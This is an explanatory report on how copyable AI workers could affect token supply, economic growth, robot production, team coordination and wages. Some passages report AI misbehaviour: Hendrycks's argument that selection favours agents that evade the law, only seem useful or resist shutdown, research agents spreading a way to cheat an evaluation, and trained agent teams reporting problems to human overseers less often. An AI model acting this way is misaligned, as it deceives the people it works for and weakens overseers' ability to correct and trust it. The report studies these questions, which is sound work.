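The case for a shortage is that demand for tokens seems to be growing about tenfold a year and capacity only 3.4-fold. Demand in May 2026 was hard to estimate, but Epoch AI produced one figure by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. That would require between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second, while the newest Nvidia chips could supply coding agents with about 6 billion. If both growth rates held, demand would exceed the supply from those chips in about five months starting from the top of that range, or in a little over three years starting from the bottom.

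Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models. It also expects everyday users to move to smaller models that will soon be as good as today's best. Anthropic had already reduced what subscribers could use at peak hours.

Li and Bye's revenue calculation suggests the opposite, since customers would have to spend $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year to buy even a fifth of the new chips' capacity at current prices. Stewart puts annualised revenue in October 2026 at $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, so this spending would be 25 to 50 times their combined revenue. If customers spent only $1 trillion a year, about what the leading developers would earn by the end of 2027 on the current trend, prices would have to be 62 to 81% lower to sell all of that fifth.

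Both outcomes are possible, partly because the two calculations measure different things. A tenfold rise in tokens brings in much less than ten times the revenue if customers keep moving to cheaper models. Lower prices would also attract new uses, so a glut might mainly push down token prices and leave few chips idle.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed but so far leans towards a shortage. In November, Epoch AI still said demand for AI chips exceeded supply. Zhu's index of prices at a given level of ability stopped falling between January and July, as expected in a shortage, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a continued decline. But OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% below the price of its predecessor, which OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists at $10 and $50.

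The largest models could easily be in short supply while small ones are very cheap. In that case, people whose work only the largest models can do would stay competitive on cost for longer than people whose work a small model can do.

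## Estimating how fast the number of copies and robots can grow

In his essay *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky uses an imaginary machine that copies people, taken from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, to ask how copying alone would affect economic growth. One adult walks in and two identical adults walk out, with the same skills and memories. Each copy costs something to make, but nobody has to raise it or send it to school.

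In Karnofsky's account, for most of history more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke in the last few hundred years because people had fewer children as they became richer. Extra output went into higher living standards instead of more workers, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Karnofsky acknowledges that people still debate how well the historical data fit this story. A Duplicator would restore the loop, because anyone with enough money could immediately turn output into more workers.

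In a small example in the essay, 100 people produce 100 units a year. Every 10 units of output lead to one more duplicate, and the 100 people's ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. If ideas keep coming in proportion to the number of people, output grows 15.5% in the first year, 33% in the ninth and 97% in the fourteenth. Growth would stay at 5% a year with new ideas but no copying, and at 10% with copying but no new ideas, so the acceleration needs both. The example makes favorable assumptions, that nothing wears out and ideas never get harder to find, but Karnofsky thinks a real Duplicator could make the world economy double every year or even every month, until it ran into limits such as energy.

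### The growth formula

Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponent a measures how much capital contributes, and is usually about a third. At that value, doubling K and L together doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 26%, and the next 26% takes twice as much new machinery. These diminishing returns are why a country can't get rich quickly just by buying machines for a workforce that hardly grows.

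If firms can manufacture labour, by buying chips and running copies on them, K and L come out of the same budget. Let M be the value of all the equipment, including those chips. As long as owners keep dividing their spending between K and L in the best proportion, output rises in step with M:

Y = B × M

growth rate of M = s × B − d

Here B is annual output per dollar of equipment, s is the share of output that owners reinvest, and d is the share of equipment that wears out each year. Suppose $100 of equipment produces $50 a year, owners reinvest 60% of that, and 20% of the equipment wears out each year. The stock of equipment then grows 10% a year and doubles in about seven years. If the same equipment produced $100 a year, the stock would grow 40% a year and double in about two years.

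Growth in this version is fast but steady. It accelerates if the copies also do research, because better technology raises B, so each dollar of equipment produces more new equipment. New ideas may get harder to find, as Karnofsky notes, in which case growth accelerates only if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty. That is hard to achieve with human researchers, but much easier with AI researchers, whose numbers can grow along with the machines.

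Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models growth without the research effect. Technology improves at a rate set outside the model, computers gradually take over human jobs, and economic growth still becomes ten or more times faster. Hanson's later book on brain emulations suggests an economy that doubles every month or so.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu asked whether AI that can replace most human labour would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They considered nine counter-arguments, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, slow automation and the difficulty of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. They thought most of these were unlikely to be decisive, but left open questions including regulation and physical bottlenecks. They concluded that such growth was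 plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

### Matching the world's workforce

A rougher estimate needs no theory of growth. It extends the recent trend in computing capacity until the copies' working hours match those of the world's workers, of whom there are about 3.6 billion. A cautious starting point is 140 million full-time equivalents, the low end of Li and Bye's range for the most capable models. Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so the time needed is

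ln(3,600 / 140) / ln(4.6) = 2.1 years

The 140 million refers to chips made from 2025 through 2027, so the two years start at the end of 2027 and finish in early 2030. The answer changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Full-time equivalents at the end of 2027 | Growth per year | Years to reach 3.6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million | 4.6-fold | 1.1 |
| 140 million | 4.6-fold | 2.1 |
| 140 million | 2.5-fold | 3.5 |
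| 140 million | 1.6-fold | 6.9 |
| 28 million (a fifth of the chips do paid work) | 4.6-fold | 3.2 |
| 28 million | 2.5-fold | 5.3 |

The 2.5-fold rate comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, partly because quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

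Part of the 4.6-fold growth came from improvements in memory and the links between chips, and engineers may not be able to repeat those gains every year. Raw computing power also grows partly through better design. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) splits the yearly growth of the leading machines into 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times as much performance per chip. If the number of chips kept growing 1.6-fold a year but nothing else improved, it would take about seven years to match the world's workforce.

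Money could also run short. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up the build-out would require dramatic economic changes. A dollar buys about 49% more chip performance each year, so for additions to computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending would reach $4.7 trillion a year after three years, about 4% of today's world output, and $13 trillion after five, about 11%. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share.

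Revenue from the copies doesn't yet cover AI capital spending. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in October 2026, about a tenth of that spending, so much of the money has to come from other businesses, investors and lenders. So far, the number of copies is growing mainly because the rest of the economy is moving resources into chips. That shift can continue for some years, but it has to end before chips absorb all investment. After that, revenue from the copies would have to pay for new ones, as in the growth formula.

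### What the weights file does not contain

Copying an AI system's file doesn't produce the memory chips needed to run the copy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and a similar share of advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor. They used only about 12% of the advanced processor chips. A chip maker that gets a sudden large order can divert processor production from phones and laptops. Almost no high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging capacity was left to divert, so making more AI chips required new plants.

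Sales of high-bandwidth memory rose from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but supply still fell short of demand. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) reported in May that the memory shortage was unlikely to end soon and that prices would rise further. It raised its forecast for the whole memory market in 2027 from $843 billion to more than $1.28 trillion. Some of that increase comes from higher prices, which don't add memory for running more copies.

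Chip supply also depends heavily on one company. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centres. A war or an earthquake there could stop growth in the number of copies and robots for years.

Electricity is a bigger problem for the best models than for cheap ones. About 860 million sessions running around the clock would work as many hours as 3.6 billion employees. If those sessions used DeepSeek V4 Pro at the efficiency measured on Nvidia's GB300 chips, they would draw around 14 gigawatts, not counting cooling. The most capable models need 11 to 58 times as much hardware per session, so the same number of sessions would draw roughly 150 to 800 gigawatts. The United States, where Stewart says 72% of the world's AI compute has gone since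 2022, uses about 500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

More efficient chips will lower those figures, but much of the recent growth has come from using more power. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing fleet drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In 2025 its power rose 3.2-fold and its estimated computing capacity 4.4-fold. If the power kept tripling every year, OpenAI alone would need about 150 gigawatts by the end of 2029. Large sites are at least being built quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre doubles every 10 months.

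Some things take time no matter how many copies work on them. Copies could design a better drug trial and run more trials in parallel, but a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years. Crops also need time to grow, concrete needs time to set, and testing whether a new chip fails after a year of use takes a year. The research part of the growth loop therefore speeds up most in fields like software and mathematics, where tests are computations. Even there, Epoch AI notes that the difficulty of dividing work among copies may cap progress.

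### How fast factories could make robots

Copies on a server can't lay bricks or change a dressing. To do the world's manual work they would need bodies, and somebody has to manufacture those one at a time. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated recent output and its growth:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
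| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

At that pace, humanoid production would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation speculative, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers so far want them for research or marketing.

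Denain and Rivière then asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and demand surged, using wartime production for comparison. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. For American tanks the rate went from 2.57-fold to 4.47-fold, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold. They conclude that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Two of the six cases they list fall outside that range. The multiplier was 1.2 for small drones during the war in Ukraine, and more than 4 for American synthetic rubber, an industry that started from almost nothing.

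The first delay is building new factories. A car or robot plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting an existing car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take a large but plausible number of factories, about 20 the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

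Parts are a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Today's output of the scarcest types would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, which is 30 times what the industry makes now but far fewer than the billions of people who do physical work. Dexterous hands tighten the limit further, because each hand in Tesla's current design has around 50 actuators. However, reducers are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres and they don't need clean rooms.

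If the demand shock came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. If output were 10 million in 2031 and doubled every year after that, the total number built would pass a billion during 2037, seven years after the copies' hours could match the workforce's on the central estimate. This projection assumes that no robots wear out and depends on a breakthrough in robotics by 2027.

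Robots that build robots would shorten this. Denain and Rivière leave the effect out because it would matter only after the first few waves of production. Using robots for final assembly would probably help only modestly, because at their upper staffing figure each factory worker already accounts for more than 80 humanoids a year. Robots would help more by making gears and motors, mining metals and building the next factories. Once they could do all of that, the growth formula would apply to physical labour too, and the doubling time would depend on how many months a robot had to work to pay for another one.

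### Whether bottlenecks stop growth or slow it

The general objection to explosive growth is that output is limited by whatever nobody can multiply. Suppose every product takes 80 hours of work that copies can do and 20 hours that only people can do. If copies take over the 80 hours at no cost and all the workers move to the other 20, the economy makes five times as many products, but even a billion more copies wouldn't raise output further. If the workers whose tasks were taken over can't retrain for the remaining ones, output doesn't rise at all.

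Defenders of fast growth answer that bottlenecks attract money and effort. In the example, automating 10 of the last 20 hours would double output again, so whoever managed it would make a fortune. The chip industry has responded to a bottleneck in much this way. When packaging was holding up production, TSMC expanded its packaging capacity roughly fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 by Epoch AI's figures. Buyers can also work around a shortage, for example by choosing a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro that runs far more sessions on the same memory.

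But investment takes time to work. Even with massive government funding in a wartime emergency, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry. Packaging grew fivefold but remained scarce because demand grew too. Shortages of things that factories can make seem more likely to delay growth by a few years than to end it.

Land is different because spending more money doesn't produce more of it. If land contributes a tenth of output, doubling all the equipment and copies raises output 1.87-fold instead of twofold. A 7% improvement in technology would make up the difference, and a large population of artificial researchers might well find one with each doubling. This calculation assumes that land's contribution stays at a tenth. If nothing could replace land, or sites with enough power and cooling, their owners would collect a growing share of income as everything else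 became plentiful, and people would also have to pay the higher land prices.

The capacity to grant legal approval can be as hard to expand as the supply of land, because investors can pay for more lawyers but can't create a second planning authority. An authority that takes three years to approve a power line delays every data centre that needs the line, and a government worried about unemployment might prefer the delay.

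## Judging whether copies work better together than people do

A company of 10,000 people gets less than 10,000 times as much done as one person. People misunderstand each other, wait for each other, and sometimes put their own interests ahead of the company's. If copies had fewer of these problems, a firm of copies could beat a firm of people even if no copy were better at its job than the employee it replaced.

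### What a firm of copies could do

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI copies would work better together than people do in *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines Google staffed entirely by AI systems that can do almost anything a person can.

Besides copying its best engineer, Google could copy a small team that had worked well together and put the copies on a thousand different projects. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that setting up an organisation can take far more work than using it, and that replacing several workers at once means repeating part of the set-up. A copied team would already have done most of that work, which could save much of the expense of building a new one.

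Patel expects an even bigger change in management. Google's chief executive can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so he depends on filtered reports from about 30,000 middle managers. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace all of those managers, and could also review every code change and answer every customer. They would send what they learned to a central version, which would absorb it and send out new copies. Patel also thinks such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue something other than the owner's interests.

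Patel gives only a 25% chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work, and models can't yet merge lessons this way. He also expects the conflict of interest between managers and shareholders to get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the firm while shareholders would know no more than they do now.

### Why copies might accept deletion

Patel takes it for granted that copies share the firm's aims. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, tried to explain how a group of brain emulations could come to share aims and keep them. He calls such a group a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for it. It would work like this:

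1. The group saves an emulation at its most productive moment, when it is rested and focused.
2. For each short task, it starts a fresh copy from the saved state, then deletes the copy and reuses the hardware. Shulman thinks this could raise output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
3. It tries different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keeps the best performer as the next template, and deletes the rest.
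4. It tests the saved version's loyalty in staged situations. New copies start with the same loyalties, and the group deletes them before their values can drift.

An emulation that wanted to go on living would resist most of this. But Shulman points out that some people don't see the loss of one copy as death if a nearly identical one carries on, and would compare it to forgetting an evening. He cites a survey about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Other people might regard deletion as death but accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. Only a few such people would be needed, since each could supply any number of copies.

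In Shulman's account, competition then makes these groups more common. If copying is unrestricted, emulations multiply until their pay barely covers the cost of their hardware. A modestly more productive group can then outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that refuse deletion can no longer afford the hardware they need to run.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he thinks ordinary contracts could achieve most of these gains, since an emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can't pay for hardware. He also doubts that shared values help much in large groups. Species and firms enforce loyalty much less in large groups than in small ones, and even workers with identical values can coordinate poorly. Constant deletion would also slow innovation, because copies adapted to different jobs might have no easy way to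 merge what they had learned. Hanson accepts, though, that workers copied from the same highly trained emulation would coordinate a bit better.

People already use trained models the way Shulman's first two steps describe. Every session starts from the same weights, and nobody has to persuade a model to let the session end. Models don't get tired, but starting afresh still helps. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), teams of agents progressed more slowly as their sessions grew longer. Letting one team continue for another 30 proposals per agent improved its result by only 1.4%, and the paper's remedy is to have the agents forget and start again.

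Loyalty test results carry over less well from one copy to another. Testing one copy gives some evidence about others with the same weights, but a model's behaviour also depends on the text in its session, which differs from copy to copy. Agents that work for the same owner can still work against each other. *From Grind to Grasp* cites a group of mathematical research agents in which some spread a way to cheat the evaluation while others tried to stop them.

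### Which systems competition selects

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) extends the argument about competition to AI systems in general. Natural selection needs variation, resemblance between generations, and variants that spread at different rates. AI systems meet all three conditions, because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and imitate whatever sells.

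The traits that help a system spread may be bad for people. Hendrycks gives the example of a firm that tells its agents "don't get caught breaking the law" instead of forbidding them to break it. Those agents have more options, so they may earn more and win more customers. Agents that only seem useful can also spread, and agents that are hard to switch off will outlast those that are easy to switch off. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help the system spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

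One objection is that companies decide which models to train, release and run, so the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. *The selfish machine* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argues that AI systems didn't need to evolve a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks for offering verbal arguments instead of a formal model, and said such a model should include the role of humans in the early days of AI.

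Even a very simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 1% of agents follow the weaker rule about the law, and their numbers grow 10% more each quarter than those of other agents. They would make up half of all agents after

ln(99) / ln(1.1) = 48 quarters

or twelve years. Now suppose developers find and withdraw a fifth of them each quarter. Their numbers relative to other agents then change by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 a quarter, so they gradually disappear. With a 10% advantage, developers only need to catch about 9% a quarter to stop the spread.

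Developers do most of the selecting today, so the comparison with wild evolution seems too strong. But Hendrycks's argument still applies if tests miss a harmful trait or if removing it would drive customers to a rival.

### Why speed and number are different advantages

Some work has to be done in order, however well the workers cooperate. Take a project that would occupy one person for 100 days. For 20 of those days, each step needs the result of the step before, while any number of workers can share the other 80. With N copies, each working k times as fast as a person, the project takes

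days = (20 + 80 / N) / k

| Team | Sequential part | Divisible part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| Four copies at human speed | 20 days | 20 days | 40 days |
| A million copies at human speed | 20 days | 7 seconds | 20 days |
| One copy at 10 times human speed | 2 days | 8 days | 10 days |
| A million copies at 10 times human speed | 2 days | under a second | 2 days |

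If a project takes one person 100 days and 20 of those days are steps that must be done in order, a million copies working at human speed can divide up only the other 80 days of work. They finish at most five times as fast as the person, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A single copy working ten times as fast as a person finishes in 10 days, sooner than the million slower copies. A million copies at that faster speed would need about two days, but if five of the 20 sequential days are spent waiting for a physical test that can't be sped up, they would need 6.5.

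Forecasts often multiply the number of AI copies by their speed. But if each step in a long task depends on the one before, the million fast copies in *AI 2027* would finish it in a fiftieth of the time that 50 million copies at human speed would take.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares a normal AI company, which has 4,000 researchers and engineers and a year to work, with a slow one that has 800 people and a week. Anyone who expects the slow company to achieve far less should also expect automated researchers, working much faster and in larger numbers, to achieve far more than today's companies do.

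### Dividing research among millions of copies

Research is harder to divide than most work. Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one team would. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) points out that standard growth models ignore this limit. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are.

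Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose productivity must double in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find, install and test several rounds of improvements. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them all at once.

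Suppose AI systems take over AI research, and each improvement in algorithms lets more of them run on the same chips. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers, growth accelerates as the standard models predict. If it lags behind the number of researchers but still outpaces the technological frontier, growth accelerates more gradually. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

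Nobody knows which case is right. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when copies replace people, because new copies can start with the same context. He also notes that AIs doing research presumably won't leave to found competitors. To measure the limit, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four agents working in parallel did no better than one on a roughly similar task, though they scored 21% higher on another problem.

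### What experiments with teams of agents found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the most careful comparisons of AI agents working alone and in small teams. The comparison covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately, while in others they debated as equals, reported to a coordinator, or did both. The single agent and the teams had the same tools and total computing budget.

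| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software fixes | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The team columns show changes relative to one agent, so the best finance teams succeeded on 63% of tasks. In the finance tasks, one agent could study company filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. The teams split this work into jobs like checking an inventory that every agent could already see, and they used up their budget on messages.

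Across all the tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. They tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where that agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The teams had at most four agents. Two of the six tests used only 20 problems each, so the smaller differences mean little.

Many earlier studies were more favourable to teams because they let the team do more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine of them. Teams had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the lead disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers from one model. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67% of the time, five debating agents 71.5%, and a plain vote among five separate answers 74.7%. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent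 Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent matched or beat five team designs when given equal thinking tokens, except when it used a long context poorly.

Debate uses many more tokens as agents are added, because every agent reads what every other agent wrote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if answers are as long as the prompt, two rounds among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers. With 50 agents, they use as many as 1,325 answers, or 66 times the tokens for ten times the agents. A coordinator avoids most of this token use. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinator of a long research run used about half a percent of the tokens or less.

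Training can also make models better at teamwork. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one model to act as a chief executive and up to eight specialists, and rewarded every agent for the result of the whole group. The full team scored 39% on a test of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the same model working alone. The team did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points, but teamwork didn't help with coding. When two models without this training were each tested in the same set-up, each model's scores fell on 12 of the 16 benchmarks.

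Most of the Avalon team's gain came from extra computing. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the team achieved about four fifths of that gain, but took roughly three times as long. As a side effect of the training, the agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, which bears on Patel's worry about shareholders. They still refused harmful actions almost every time.

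Much larger teams have succeeded on at least one very hard problem. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at a cost of millions of dollars. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens they wrote would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. One session writing 35 tokens a second would need about 270 years to write that many. The effort began on 1 September and was complete, including a computer check of the proof, by 6 September. Nobody has reported how a team of 1,000 would have done, so the result doesn't show how many of the agents were useful.

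These studies show that current models gain little from working in a team unless the work divides naturally or the deadline is short. They don't show whether copies cooperate better than people do, because they all compare teams of agents with single agents rather than with teams of people, who also hold meetings and duplicate work.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Hendrycks calls it an "iron law" that a group of AI systems is more accurate than a single one. This holds when the members make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

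Forecasting shows the same weakness. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

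independent ones. At a correlation of 0.77, a thousand forecasters are worth 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2, a thousand people are worth five. Those three models came from different companies, so copies of one model would probably do even worse.

Copies' tendency to make the same mistakes matters less when their answers are easy to check. If a computer can verify a proof, only one of 10,000 attempts needs to succeed. But a firm that asks a thousand copies whether to enter a new market can't check their answers this way, and their agreement is little better evidence than one copy's opinion.

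Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because they can alter models much more freely than anyone can alter a brain. So far, better models seem to have become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to match.

People could supply some of the missing variety, even if they are less accurate. If a person's errors are independent of the model's, a simple average of their two forecasts is more accurate than the model alone as long as the person's mean squared error is less than three times the model's. Hendrycks expects the benefit of including people to disappear once AI systems are far enough ahead, just as adding toddlers to a jury wouldn't improve its verdicts.

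## Working out wages when a copy can do any job

If copies could do every job people do, with robot bodies where needed, no employer would pay a person more than a copy costs for the same work. Economists who study this case therefore start from what an hour of a copy's work costs. Hanson concludes that a person probably couldn't live on that amount. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that average wages would be higher than in a world without AGI, even though almost all income would go to compute.

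### Hanson's wage formula

Hanson's calculation is about brain emulations, but it applies to any worker that firms can copy. Once factories can make the hardware quickly, he says in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, the wage for each type of job must fall to

wage = hardware + training cost / number of trained copies + reward for competing

Hardware here means renting and running the machine. The reward for competing is the extra pay needed to bring a second productive supplier into the market. Without it, nobody would pay to train a rival that has to compete on price from the first day.

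Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour and training a contract lawyer costs $50 million. If 10,000 copies of the lawyer each work 5,000 hours, training adds $1 to the cost of each hour. If it takes another 50 cents an hour to attract a competitor, the wage is $2.50. That covers the copy's hardware and training, but a person working 2,000 hours a year at the same rate would earn $5,000, too little for food and rent in a rich country.

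The wage depends heavily on how many copies share the cost of training. If clients need only 100 of these lawyers, training adds $100 an hour and the wage is $101.50, so a person who already knows the job could keep it. This makes rare jobs safer than common ones, although a general-purpose model that needs little extra training for each job would remove most of that protection.

Workers couldn't easily hold out for higher wages. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined an emulated contract lawyer who agrees to a new copy whenever the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. The copy borrows money to buy its hardware and repays the loan from its wages. Other lawyers may refuse to copy themselves, but one willing lawyer can fill every vacancy, so the wage falls to the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. Hanson later estimated that once emulations of 1,000 different people were competing,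 and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds were available, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the hardware cost, or no more than about $4 an hour in the example.

Hanson calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall until they barely keep workers alive. Human populations now grow too slowly for that, but factories could make copies fast enough. The wage could then fall to a copy's subsistence level, the cost of its hardware and electricity, which may not be enough to feed a person.

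High skill wouldn't help much either. In a passage from *The Age of Em* quoted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson points out that the best worker is as easy to copy as any other. If lawyers and janitors cost about the same, firms will hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now.

The formula gives low wages only if hardware is cheap. If chips were so scarce that the machine in the example rented for $30 an hour, the wage would be $31.50 and a person could live on it. A minimum wage for copies could also keep wages up, but Hanson expects that business would move to places without one and that owners would run hidden copies.

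### Why machines could raise wages first

Machines have mostly raised wages since the Industrial Revolution, and Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* shows how the same theory can explain both that rise and a later collapse. It writes output as

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

This is the earlier growth formula with M added for computers that help workers without replacing them. Labour, L, includes people and any machines that can do a person's whole job. Competitive employers pay each worker what one more worker would add to output, which is α × Y / L.

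At first, machines that can replace a worker cost too much for anyone to buy, so L grows only with the human population. Ordinary computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, and Y and wages rise. Eventually a machine worker becomes cheap enough to be worth buying. From then on, a person can earn only what it costs to own such a machine for a year:

wage = machine price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

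Someone who buys a machine forgoes the interest that money would have earned, and the machine loses value as cheaper new ones come out. If machine prices halve every two years, so do wages. A salary of $50,000 would fall to about $1,600 after ten years.

With Hanson's cautious inputs, economic growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so output doubles about every 18 months and grows roughly a hundredfold in ten years. People who kept a fixed share of the world's capital would become much richer even as their wages collapsed.

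In a more gradual version, machines take over jobs one at a time, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. A person's wage is then the machine's wage multiplied by the person's advantage in the next job machines will take over. Wages can keep rising if people always have jobs left in which their advantage is large enough, and if that advantage grows faster than machine prices fall. If the advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as machine prices.

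Machines could also take over jobs quickly. Suppose people's advantage over machines is three times as large in a job three quarters of the way along the list as in one a quarter of the way along. If machine prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to three quarters in four years.

Hanson allows one exception. If rich people want some services only from other people, perhaps for status, those services could keep a fixed share of total income. With a share of 5%, human wages would rise with the economy again, and output would double every 27 months instead of 18.

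### Caplan's criticisms

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, criticised much of *The Age of Em* but agreed with its forecast for wages. He had already written on Econlib that cheap, near-perfect substitutes would push the wages of people and machines down to subsistence, but that people would live well on the land, capital and robots they owned.

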